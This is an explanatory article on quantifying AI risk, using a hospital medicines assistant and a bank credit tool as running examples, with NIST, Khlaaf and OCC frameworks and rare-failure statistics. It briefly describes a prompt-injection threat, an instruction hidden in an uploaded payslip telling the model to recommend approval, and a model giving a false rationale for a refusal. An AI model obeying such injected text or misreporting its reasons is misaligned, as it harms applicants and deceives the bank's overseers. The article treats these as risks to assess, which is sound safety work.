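# Quantifying AI risks in advance: measurable outcomes and threat-based risk assessment

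## What risk, hazard, threat and outcome mean

AI risk assessment means working out, before an AI system does harm, what could go wrong, how often, how badly, and whom it would affect. Engineers have asked the same questions about nuclear reactors, aircraft and chemical plants for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work. Other terms come from computer security and describe risk in terms of attackers. People who assess AI systems borrow from both fields, so the same word can mean different things in different documents.

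*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) recalls that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it. *Framing Risk* (2023) offers a serviceable definition for AI. It is part of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is now revising the framework. It defines risk as a composite of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences, whether good or bad. For harmful events, this means combining the likelihood of harm with its severity. The harm may affect individuals, communities, organisations, society and the environment, among others.

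### Three questions

That leaves open how the two parts go together. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, took the question "what is the risk?" and split it into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? One set of answers makes a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

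*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Kaplan later advised starting by writing down the scenario in which everything goes as planned. For example, a hospital might put a chat assistant on its website to answer patients' questions about their medicines. The assistant runs on a general-purpose language model, which handles almost any kind of text and was not designed for pharmacy. In the planned scenario, a patient asks when to take a tablet and gets the right answer. The table below lists some departures from this plan. The numbers are invented and assume that at most one of these departures happens in a year.

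| Scenario | Probability in a year | Patients needing treatment | Product | Probability of at least this much harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant confuses two drugs with similar names | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.111 |
| A model update brings in a dosing error, which staff notice after a week | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.011 |
| An intruder alters the drug reference that the assistant consults | 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.001 |

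Many engineers define risk as probability multiplied by consequence. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives this definition alongside Kaplan and Garrick's. The product has a unit, such as patients or euros per year, and a manager can compare it with the cost of a safeguard. But Kaplan and Garrick thought the multiplication misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a common mishap, as in the table, where every row comes out at 0.2 patients a year. They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. Two hundred extra patients may overwhelm a hospital that could easily treat two.

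The last column still shows the difference. Each figure in it is the sum of the probabilities in that row and all the rows below, so 0.011 is the chance that twenty or more patients need treatment. Kaplan and Garrick called the plot of these figures against the damage a risk curve. The best-known risk curves came from the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American investigation of nuclear power plants.

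The *p* for the hospital's assistant is a degree of confidence, because nobody has run the assistant long enough to count how often each outcome occurs. Kaplan and Garrick used "probability" for a degree of confidence and kept "frequency" for the result of repeated trials. They calibrated confidence with a lottery basket. Someone about to draw blindfolded from coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 has a certain confidence of drawing 632 or lower, and "probability 0.632" means that same degree of confidence about anything, including an event that can happen only once. To people who say there is too little data to use probability, they replied that a shortage of data is exactly the situation that calls for it. Their definition explains what a number like 0.001 means, but not whether it is a good estimate.

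The list of scenarios is a weaker point. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that no finite list can cover the infinite number of possible scenarios, and that the real worry is the scenario nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this, but noted that it applies equally to every alternative, including the decision not to build a reactor. They proposed adding a row called "other" with its own probability. Analysts always know that nothing in this row has happened yet, because otherwise they would have listed it. That is some evidence of low risk for a reactor design with many years of service, but very little for an assistant whose supplier replaced the underlying model last month, where the "other" row could plausibly hold most of the risk.

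### Hazard, threat, failure and harm in one system

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Khlaaf (2023) took this definition from safety engineering in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, and complained that writers on AI use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. Under this definition, the assistant's tendency to confuse similar drug names is a hazard even if nobody has yet taken the wrong tablet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than thirty countries and international organisations helped to guide, defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Each wrong answer would then be a hazard. The choice of definition affects any count of hazards, because one condition can produce thousands of events.

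A threat is an adversary, such as the intruder who alters the drug reference, or something an adversary might do. In computer security, as Khlaaf explains, the term covers undesirable events that affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and in practice assessors can treat a threat as one type of hazard. Some hazards are not threats, such as the confusion of drug names, which nobody intends.

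Khlaaf follows an international engineering vocabulary in which a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function, or cannot perform it within specified limits. For example, a programmer's error may leave a fault in the software, which causes a failure when a patient's question triggers it. The assistant also fails if it goes offline for a night, even if patients telephone the ward instead and come to no harm.

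Harm is the loss that people, organisations, society or the environment actually suffer, such as a patient's kidney damage or the compensation a hospital pays. It can happen even when a system works as its designers specified. For example, an AI assistant might correctly tell someone how much of a common drug is dangerous, and that person might use the answer to poison a relative. Khlaaf emphasises this possibility, and accuses developers who equate safety with a system doing what they intended of abdicating responsibility for safety. Safety engineers look for harms that result from a system's intended behaviour as well as from its failures. By that standard, a test that checks only whether the assistant answers correctly is incomplete.

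Now suppose the hospital has a pharmacist check every answer that mentions a dose. Some risk remains, because pharmacists get tired and some dangerous answers mention no dose. NIST, borrowing from an international standard, calls the risk left after risk treatment "residual risk". Kaplan and Garrick expressed the idea as a rough equation, risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, in which adding safeguards reduces the risk but never to zero. NIST asks providers to document the residual risk because it falls on the people who use the system or are affected by it.

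### Why a capability is only a source of risk

The poisoner used the extensive pharmacological knowledge contained in the model under the hospital's assistant. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes model capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". The harm also depends on who uses the model, their motive, what they target and how well the target defends itself. In a cyberattack, a better model may raise the chance that one step succeeds, let an attacker try more often, or allow a novice to try at all. How much the harm grows depends on whether failed steps, too few attempts or lack of skill had been limiting attackers, and this varies by kind of attack.

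Kaplan and Garrick illustrated the distinction with the ocean, which is a hazard to everyone but is very risky to cross in a rowboat and not in a liner. In a footnote, they formally defined a hazard as a set of pairs (*s*, *x*), each a scenario and its damage, without the likelihood. The hospital's table without its probabilities would therefore be a list of hazards. A model's score on a pharmacology exam is evidence about one step in several possible scenarios, but it provides even less than a list of hazards because it includes neither a full scenario nor the damage.

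Using a capability score to measure risk can overstate or understate the risk. The same pharmacology knowledge may carry little risk in a drug company's internal tool, where specialists read every answer. A reassuring score can also hide a hazard. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores (results on standard tests) stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another study they cite, models with strong benchmark results gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting.

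### What makes assessment in advance hard

For the vast majority of AI risks, there is still limited systematic data on how common and how severe the harms are, according to Computer Weekly's account of the 2026 safety report. Insurers pricing fire cover, by contrast, can start from records of past fires. Databases of AI incidents exist, but Jackson and colleagues warn that their contents depend on who chooses to report, and that entries often omit what the AI contributed to the incident. NIST points out that when an organisation cannot measure a risk, that does not mean the risk is either high or low.

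A second difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use. Classical safety methods for reactors and aircraft assume that analysts can say beforehand, at least broadly, how a system may fail, which they can do because they know what the system is for. Khlaaf argues that general models lack a stated range of operation, and that their many possible applications make their risk "intractable" to evaluate. On this view, the hospital can assess risk more easily than the company that made the model, because it knows that its users are patients and that the subject is medicines, even if some patients will ask about other things.

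The hospital also has not seen the developer's internal test results, and the developer has not seen the hospital's patients. Kaplan and Garrick held that risk is relative to the observer. In their example, a man in Los Angeles saw no danger in reaching into his mailbox because he did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. The developer and the hospital can each work honestly from what they know and arrive at different risks for the same assistant. NIST lists this difference among the obstacles to measuring risk, and adds that an organisation deploying a model may not realise that its own use brings risks the developer never considered.

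The abilities of the best AI systems also improve significantly from month to month, according to Bengio and colleagues. They report that over roughly a year, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete went from those taking a human programmer under ten minutes to those taking about half an hour. A risk estimate made at the start of such a year may describe a system that people no longer use by the end of it. The hospital's assistant can change without any action by the hospital if the supplier updates the underlying model. Bengio and colleagues say this creates an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for good evidence.

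### Assessment and management

Risk assessment means finding risks, estimating them and reporting the result. The result may be an adjective, such as "small", or numerical. For numerical results, Paté-Cornell (2025) still follows Kaplan and Garrick in computing the probability and consequences of each scenario. Risk management is the wider activity of deciding what to do and doing it. Khlaaf treats assessment as one component of management and observes that people often conflate the two. In Bengio and colleagues' scheme, management includes identifying, analysing, evaluating and reducing risks, and governing the whole process; assessment covers the first three.

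Separating the assessment of a risk from the decision about whether to accept it shows where a disagreement lies. Suppose the hospital's assessors estimate that there is about a one in a hundred chance per year that twenty or more patients will be injured. Whether to launch the assistant also depends on what it replaces, what it saves, and how much risk the hospital is prepared to bear, which NIST calls risk tolerance and deliberately does not prescribe. Two hospitals could therefore accept the same estimate and decide differently without either having miscalculated. If a director disputes the estimate itself, however, evidence might settle the disagreement.

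### Two words with double meanings

The word "outcome" can mean different things in AI risk assessment. In the AI RMF, it is often a result that an organisation's own process should achieve, such as a written record of who is responsible for the system. In outcome-based assessment, it is something that happens to people, such as a patient taking the wrong dose or nearly doing so. A hospital could achieve every outcome of the first kind and still injure patients, so readers learn little from a claim that a company "measures outcomes" unless they know which kind it measures.

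The meaning of "threat model" varies just as much. Security engineers usually mean an account of how somebody might attack the system. Microsoft's guidance uses the phrase this way, and adds AI-specific weaknesses to the familiar software ones, such as inputs crafted to deceive a model, tampering with the model, and model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's responses to work out the data behind it. AI developers also use the phrase for attacks on the outside world that somebody carries out with the system's help. Bengio and colleagues describe Meta's threat-modelling exercises as attempts to anticipate how people might misuse its models. They define threat modelling in one place as identifying threats and vulnerabilities to a system, and in another as mapping how AI-related risks may come about, which is broad enough to include accidents.

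In the hospital example, a security engineer's threat model would include the intruder who alters the drug reference, and a misuse threat model would include the poisoner. Neither would include the confusion of two similar drug names, because it involves no adversary. Yet in the invented table, that confusion is by far the most likely way for a patient to get hurt.

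## Mapping a system to its setting and the people it affects

The hospital and the model's developer can say little about the medicines assistant's risk until someone writes down where it will run, who will rely on its answers and which outside parts it depends on. NIST calls this mapping, and its AI RMF lists many things to record.

### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the management of AI risk into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern applies to the whole organisation and covers matters such as who answers for which decisions, staff training, and keeping an inventory of AI systems and retiring old ones. Under Map, staff describe a single system in its setting and look for what could go wrong. Under Measure, they choose metrics for those risks and test the system, and under Manage, they decide how to respond. The actions are not a checklist and need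 not happen in order, although NIST expects most organisations to set up governance first and then start with Map. The framework is voluntary, and an organisation may use only the parts that suit it.

By the end of mapping, the organisation should know enough about the system's likely effects to make an initial "go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy it. If it proceeds, staff should keep the map current as the setting and the system's capabilities change. For the hospital, that would mean reviewing the map whenever the supplier updates the model.

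### What the assessor writes down

The Map function has five categories, which NIST splits into eighteen subcategories. Map 1 covers context and takes the most writing. For the medicines assistant, the assessor would record its purpose, the settings where people will use it, the laws and professional norms that apply there, the kinds of people who will use it, and what they expect of it. Users' expectations can create hazards. If the assistant has no access to medical records, a patient who assumes it has read theirs may not mention an allergy. A pharmacology exam for the model would not reveal this hazard.

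Under Map 1, the hospital also has to describe its mission, the value it hopes to get from the assistant, how much risk it will tolerate, and the requirements it has gathered from the people involved. NIST's sample requirement is that "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". The assessor also notes who took part in the mapping, since NIST wants a mix of disciplines and backgrounds. A team of programmers might not consider that some patients cut tablets in half to save money.

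Under Map 2, the assessor identifies the kind of system. A generative model composes its own answers, so it can go wrong in ways that a program choosing from approved answers cannot. The entry also covers the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will use and oversee its output. A model whose training data ends in the spring has no information about a drug's withdrawal that summer unless the drug reference supplies it. The entry also includes plans for testing, including whether the test questions resemble the ones real patients ask.

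Map 3 deals with expected benefits and costs, "compared with appropriate benchmarks". The hospital might hope for fewer calls to the ward and for answers at three in the morning. It would weigh these benefits against the harm from wrong answers, financial or otherwise, and could compare the result with how its telephone line performs now. At this stage, the assessor also sets the scope of the application and describes how staff will learn to operate and supervise the system.

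Map 4 covers third-party parts. The hospital bought the language model from one company and the drug reference from another, so it would list both, along with the legal risks of each (such as copyright infringement) and the hospital's own controls on each. This entry may be short and unsatisfying because, as NIST acknowledges, a developer may not be open about how it measured the risks, and its measures may not match those of its customers.

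Map 5 covers impacts on individuals, groups, communities, organisations and society. The assessor estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, helpful or harmful, using the expected use, experience with similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. This is probably the hardest entry, because the Core lists sources of evidence but gives no method for turning an incident report into a probability.

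Mapping should also include people who never use the system because, as NIST warns, the people who may be harmed "are not always direct users of a system". For example, a father might ask the assistant about a dose for his daughter, or nurses may have to take calls from patients whom the assistant has confused. If the hospital closes its telephone line to save money, patients without internet access lose a service even if all the assistant's answers are correct, so testing its conversations would not uncover that harm.

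### The operational design domain

Khlaaf proposes using the description of a system's setting as the boundary for its assessment. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose engineers specify an operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the car should work, such as motorways in clear weather. Evidence that the car drives safely in those conditions does not show that it would be safe on a city street in a storm. Once the conditions are written down, engineers can also ask what might take the car outside them.

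Khlaaf's version for AI has five categories. The application is the field of use, such as health, finance or law, and each intended use gets its own assessment. Users and agents include the people who operate the system, those it makes judgements about, those whose data went into it, and the workers who labelled that data. The vector is the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as the training data, the source code or the interface. Protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race, are included because most of the harms that researchers have identified fall disproportionately on protected groups. Assets are what the organisation could lose, including computing equipment, staff and money.

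Organisations often say that there is a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human is for. Khlaaf refines the category of users and agents with a list of nine possible roles for that person, borrowed from legal scholars. They include correcting the system, slowing a process down, and being accountable for the result. If the hospital writes down that its pharmacist is there to correct doses, somebody can check whether the pharmacist has time to read them.

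To find hazards, an assessor chooses an application and a level of detail, then goes through all the other categories and considers what could go wrong where they intersect. In one of Khlaaf's worked entries, the training data for a skin-cancer classifier underrepresents some groups. The trigger is using the classifier on a patient who is not white, the vector is training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the possible effect is that the patient's cancer goes undetected. In another entry, data labellers have to read material promoting hate crimes against people of their own gender identity and may suffer lasting mental illness, a harm that neither the customer nor the person typing questions would encounter.

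The method is thorough, but this makes it laborious to apply. For a single application, Khlaaf's lists contain eight kinds of user or agent, nineteen protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which makes more than a thousand combinations before the assessor considers any vectors. Most would be empty, but the assessor would still have to judge which to skip. The result is a list of hazards with severities but no likelihoods, because Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood to future work.

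### Can anyone assess a model before its uses are known?

A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess them all. In March 2023, Khlaaf proposed using an operational design domain to address this problem. Khlaaf compares the approach to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and don't certify a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore thinks assessors should evaluate one use at a time, and that insisting on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task would be unproductive.

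However, a developer has to decide whether to release a model before most of its uses exist. NIST, which was not responding to Khlaaf, notes that developers often have no information about how people may use their systems, but still expects them to manage the risk. There are good reasons for this. Only the developer can inspect the training data or change the model, and a flaw in either passes to every customer at once. The poisoner from the earlier example is also outside any domain that the hospital would write down. A carmaker can stop automated driving from switching on outside motorways, but a text box accepts any question.

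Khlaaf's argument still limits what the developer can conclude before release. The developer can look for hazards such as dangerous knowledge, recurring errors and weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but it cannot tell how many patients a year will take the wrong dose. That depends on how many patients there are, what they ask and whether a pharmacist checks the answers. The developer can guess at these or assume typical values, but the hospital has to supply the real ones.

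### One model, two settings

Suppose the supplier of the model behind the medicines assistant also sells it to a bank, which uses it to read loan applications. The table gives invented examples of what an assessor might write for each use, with headings from NIST and Khlaaf.

| What the assessor records | Clinic's advice assistant at the hospital | Bank's credit tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer questions about medicines that patients already take | Summarise loan applications and recommend a decision |
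| Users | Patients, and relatives asking for them | Loan officers |
| Affected people who never use it | Children and others who rely on a carer; ward staff | Applicants, their families and guarantors |
| Third-party parts | Language model, drug reference | Language model, credit records |
| Likely vectors | Patients' typed questions, the drug reference | Uploaded documents, the bank's past decisions |
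| Protected characteristics to examine first | Age, pregnancy, disability, language | Race, sex, marital status, national origin |
| Assets | Patient records, staff time | Applicants' financial data, the bank's money |
| Expected benefit | Fewer calls to the ward, answers at night | Faster and more consistent decisions |

The hospital's list of hazards might include confusing similar drug names, giving advice that is safe for most adults but dangerous in pregnancy, and reassuring someone who should be calling an ambulance. None of these apply to the bank, whose assessor would worry that the model infers an applicant's ethnicity from a name or address and marks the application down. The model might also misread an income figure, or explain a refusal with a plausible reason that played no part in the recommendation. The bank's list would also include a threat, since an applicant could hide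 an instruction to recommend approval in an uploaded payslip.

The two lists also differ in who can notice an error. A patient reads the assistant's answer and may find it odd, so a button for reporting bad answers would catch some mistakes. The loan officer who reads the bank's summary loses nothing if it is unfair, and the applicant never sees it. A bank that relied on complaints from users would therefore hear from loan officers rather than applicants. It would also struggle to learn from its own records, because an applicant it wrongly turns away never gets the chance to repay the loan.

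Some entries would appear on both lists, including made-up facts, leaks of personal data, and changes in behaviour after the supplier updates the model. These come from the model or the way it is supplied, and the developer is well placed to check for them once on behalf of all its customers. But even a shared hazard leads to different harms in different settings. A made-up number could put someone in intensive care within hours if it appears in a dose, or cause a family to lose their house if it appears in a loan file.

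### Whether to build the system at all

An organisation that maps an AI system usually already wants to have one. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022), a US civil rights organisation, raised this problem in its comments on the second draft of NIST's framework. It called for more guidance on whether to build or deploy an AI system at all, and on alternatives that don't use AI. The draft already mentioned go/no-go decisions, but the ACLU objected that in places it presented ending a project as a drastic measure, when it may be an ordinary choice, for instance if a system costs too much or is slightly more harmful than something simpler.

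In one of the ACLU's examples, an agency uses a system to look for fraudulent claims for public benefits. The agency might spend millions building the system, millions auditing it, and millions paying people it wrongly refused. Doing without the system could be cheaper overall, even if the agency paid out more in benefits. The ACLU also noted that for some large classes of tasks, a simple linear regression (a formula that adds up a few weighted variables) can do better than any more sophisticated AI. A bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan has good reason to try linear regression before buying a language model.

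The ACLU wanted organisations to record every alternative they considered, AI or otherwise, and how they chose between them. It also wanted them to publish the conditions under which they would end the project. Its third suggestion was the "premortem", in which a team imagines that the system has failed and tries to explain why. This takes an afternoon and may turn up scenarios that would otherwise stay in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row.

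The ACLU made these proposals because it thought it unrealistic to expect a company to use a voluntary framework to decide against profiting from a tool it had already paid for. It also wanted communities affected by AI to be key decision-makers, whereas the draft gave them a "consultative" role.

In version 1.0, NIST says that mapping informs a decision about "the need for an AI solution", and the Manage function refers to viable non-AI alternatives, but none of the eighteen Map subcategories mentions them. The hospital could fill in every entry without working out what two more pharmacists on the telephone would cost. Affected communities are still only consulted, "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation that wants the system decides how much to consult them.

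The ACLU also pointed out that settings change. When the pandemic altered how people worked, travelled and shopped, many predictive models stopped being valid even though nobody had changed them. The draft recommended testing a system in conditions similar to those in which it would be deployed, but did not describe checking later whether the deployment still resembled the test conditions. An operational design domain has the same weakness unless somebody monitors whether the system is still operating within it.

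Sometimes the system itself causes the change. The ACLU describes a medical system that ranks patients by what similar cases have cost. Black patients have historically received less care, so their costs are lower and the system underestimates their needs. If doctors follow its rankings, these patients again receive less care, which makes the low estimates look correct in the next set of records. To catch this, an assessor would have to map who uses the system, where its training data came from, and where its decisions will end up.

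### The framework's revision and a new name for AI

NIST published version 1.0 in 2023. In August 2026, its website noted that a revised version was in progress but gave no publication date. The categories above remain current until that version appears.

The revised framework may use a different term for AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in their official communications. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the instruction covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Statutes keep the old term, and agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The order also gave the president's science and technology assistant 60 days to propose legislation on a federal definition.

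The change is easy to misunderstand because AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. The new federal usage covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI, including the hospital's assistant, so "SI risk" in an agency document does not necessarily mean risk from such a powerful system.

### How US bank examiners sort uses of AI

The new term appears in *Super Intelligence* (2026), guidance issued on 4 November by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. The guidance is a framework for examiners who review how banks use AI, and it includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers.

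Under this approach, how a use is classified may depend on its potential consequences, how much the bank lets the system decide or do by itself (the "transfer of agency"), and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication does not determine the classification. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists further factors a bank might consider, including whether it can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is, what permissions the system has, and which other systems depend on it.

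If the bank's credit tool only drafts internal memos, a mistake wastes some of an employee's time. If it recommends loan decisions to an officer, a mistake can reach a customer, but the officer has a chance to stop it. If it approves loans and pays out the money, nobody may notice a mistake until the money is gone. The risk rises across these three uses even if the model stays the same. The OCC suggests that tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation may be appropriate for the riskier uses.

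According to the law firm's summary, a bank may also document what a system should and should not do, who may use it, which data it can access, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. This is close to an operational design domain for a system that can take actions as well as answer questions. Khlaaf does not list permissions as a separate category, though they matter much more once a model can move money.

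The OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will presumably read it anyway to learn what an examiner may ask about.

The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. An unfair refusal by the credit tool counts as a compliance problem, and a bad loan as a credit loss. This is practical because banks already track both and have years of records for comparison. But the OCC does not require a bank to add up the risk from AI across categories. If the same model reads loan applications, screens payments for fraud and answers customers, one faulty update could cause losses in three departments, and each loss might look tolerable to the people who recorded it.

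## Turning a harm into a measurable outcome

The hospital's map lists hazards in words, such as "reassures someone who should be calling an ambulance". To count these, someone must first decide what qualifies as an instance and how many chances there were for one to occur. A measurable outcome is a harm or near-harm that can be counted in this way. It has a unit, a denominator, a period and an affected group, and a figure that lacks any of them is easy to misread.

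### From a worry to a rate

Suppose a patient has a severe reaction to a new tablet, describes it to the medicines assistant, gets a reassuring answer and stays at home. The harm is the injury or death that earlier treatment would have prevented. The hospital can't rely on counting these harms, because it would learn of some late and others never. It needs to measure an event it can see in the conversation.

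One candidate outcome is the missed urgent case, in which a patient describes symptoms that need same-day care and the answer does not tell them to seek it. Two doctors read each transcript separately, and a third settles disagreements. This definition leaves out patients who never mention the worrying symptom, so the hospital might also check which patients went to an emergency department within three days.

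The next step is to choose a denominator, which could be messages, conversations, patients or urgent cases. The choice matters because a redesign that splits each long conversation into two short ones would halve the rate per conversation, even if just as many patients stay at home. Drug safety has the same problem when choosing between patients and patient-years, and *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends a different probability calculation for each. The hospital picks 10,000 conversations because the number of conversations is already recorded in its logs.

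It sets the period at three months, groups patients by the language they write in, and uses the nurses who would otherwise answer as the human baseline. It chooses the test only after making these decisions. During the trial, nurses reply to patients' typed questions, and the assistant drafts its own answers to the same questions, which patients never see. The doctors judge both sets of answers without knowing who wrote which. All the figures below are invented.

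| Language | Conversations | Urgent cases | Assistant's misses | Assistant, per 10,000 conversations | Nurses' misses | Nurses, per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 34,000 | 680 | 17 | 5 | 34 | 10 |
| Polish | 4,000 | 80 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Arabic | 2,000 | 40 | 7 | 35 | 2 | 10 |
| All | 40,000 | 800 | 28 | 7 | 40 | 10 |

Overall, the assistant does better than the nurses, but it misses urgent cases seven times as often in Arabic as in English. With only seven misses in Arabic, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14 to 72 per 10,000 (a 95% interval). Even the low end is well above the English rate, so the assistant almost certainly serves Arabic speakers worse than English speakers. It is less clear whether the nurses serve Arabic speakers better than the assistant does, because the nurses' two misses are compatible with a true rate from about 1 to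 36 per 10,000.

The same 28 misses can be reported as 7 per 10,000 conversations or as 3.5% of urgent cases. Among Arabic speakers' urgent cases, the miss rate is 17.5%. A press office would probably prefer the rate per conversation because it looks smaller, but the rate among urgent cases is more relevant to a patient with chest pain because it measures how often emergencies like theirs are missed.

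A missed urgent case is still not a harm, since the patient may call an ambulance anyway. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for linking test evidence to deployment decisions, keeps the two apart. Where severity has a natural scale, the expected loss per conversation from this kind of failure is

P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

If a quarter of the misses led to harm, and each harmed patient spent two extra days in hospital, 7 misses per 10,000 conversations would add 3.5 hospital days. The transcripts provide only the miss rate, and separate evidence is needed for the share of misses that lead to harm and for the extra days per harmed patient. Srivastava also requires assessors to fix the unit and the period before they calculate.

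Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues ran such a test on ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They gave it 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. Three physicians had independently assigned each case a level of urgency. The tool recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies and too much in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a summary for American family physicians. The study's abstract, in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gives 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies. These must be the shares that the tool got right, although a reader could easily take them for error rates because they appear in a sentence about dangerous failures.

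The 52% is a share of emergencies, so the hospital should compare it with 3.5%, not with 7 per 10,000. The comparison is still loose, because the researchers designed their cases as a stress test, whereas the hospital took whatever patients typed.

### The rule of three

Suppose the supplier improves the model, and the hospital now wants evidence that it misses fewer than 1 urgent case per 10,000 conversations. If the true miss rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of *n* conversations without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

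(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. By this rule, a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean conversations. The exact formula gives 29,956, along with 2,995 for a bound of 1 in 1,000 and 299 for 1 in 100. For very small tests, the rule slightly overstates the bound. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, where the rule gives 15% and 6%.

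The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one test in twenty would find no failures. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the assistant is safe, which would also depend on how likely a rate above the bound was before the test.

A single miss raises the number of conversations needed from 30,000 to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on software trained by trial and error, warns that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. It suggests adding trials only while a pass still looks feasible. The hospital would have to plan any extra trials in advance, because a tester who keeps going until the results look good loses the 95% guarantee.

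Drug regulators use the rule to estimate the maximum likely rate of side effects that no trial participant suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. But the upper bound is high when the group is small. If the assistant had missed no urgent case in its 2,000 Arabic conversations, the upper bound would still be 15 per 10,000, which is worse than the nurses' observed rate. At the trial's pace, the hospital would need nearly four years to collect 30,000 Arabic conversations.

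The hospital could test the assistant on fewer cases by using only urgent ones. In the trial, one conversation in fifty was urgent, so missing fewer than 1 per 10,000 conversations means missing fewer than 1 in 200 urgent cases. By the rule of three, showing this takes 600 urgent cases with no misses. The hospital could draw these cases from old records. The number needed depends on the one-in-fifty share. If that share doubled in a bad winter, the same assistant would miss twice as many cases per 10,000 conversations.

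A small test that finds no failures provides very little evidence about how often rare failures occur. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers someone deciding whether a harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. If they initially think the two are equally likely, 520 trials without a failure should lower their probability for the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. One failure in those trials would instead raise it to about 61%. The same clean test is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100, however, and Kaur objects to dismissing such tests altogether.

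Kaur also shows that a test needs far fewer trials when it clearly separates safe systems from unsafe ones. One attempt at an attack that works on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones gives the tester as much information as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. This is a reason to have experienced triage nurses write difficult cases for the assistant. Failures on those cases would reveal weaknesses but would not give the hospital its rate per 10,000.

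### When the rule breaks down

The derivation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. If staff write them in full sentences, the 30,000 clean trials apply only to patients who write that way too. Wording can matter a lot. Many patients play down their symptoms, and when the case description in the ChatGPT Health study did so, the odds of a less urgent recommendation were 11.7 times as high, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026).

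It also assumes that the trials are independent. The 960 responses in that study came from only 60 cases, and a model that misjudges a case once will probably misjudge variations of it. If all the responses had been correct, the rule would give an upper bound of 0.3% for 960 independent trials but 5% for 60. The appropriate bound is somewhere in between, and probably nearer 5% if the variations made little difference to the answers. *Physical AI* raises the same concern about robot trials that share an operator or a set-up.

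The system also has to stay the same during testing. The hospital handles about 160,000 conversations a year, so it needs about ten weeks to collect 30,000. If the supplier updates the model every month, the hospital never finishes testing any one version. Srivastava proposes attaching each piece of evidence to an exact configuration, with an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, but presents the idea as untested. When one component changes, only the evidence that depends on it lapses. For example, replacing the drug reference would invalidate the count of missed urgent cases but not the test of the chat window's login.

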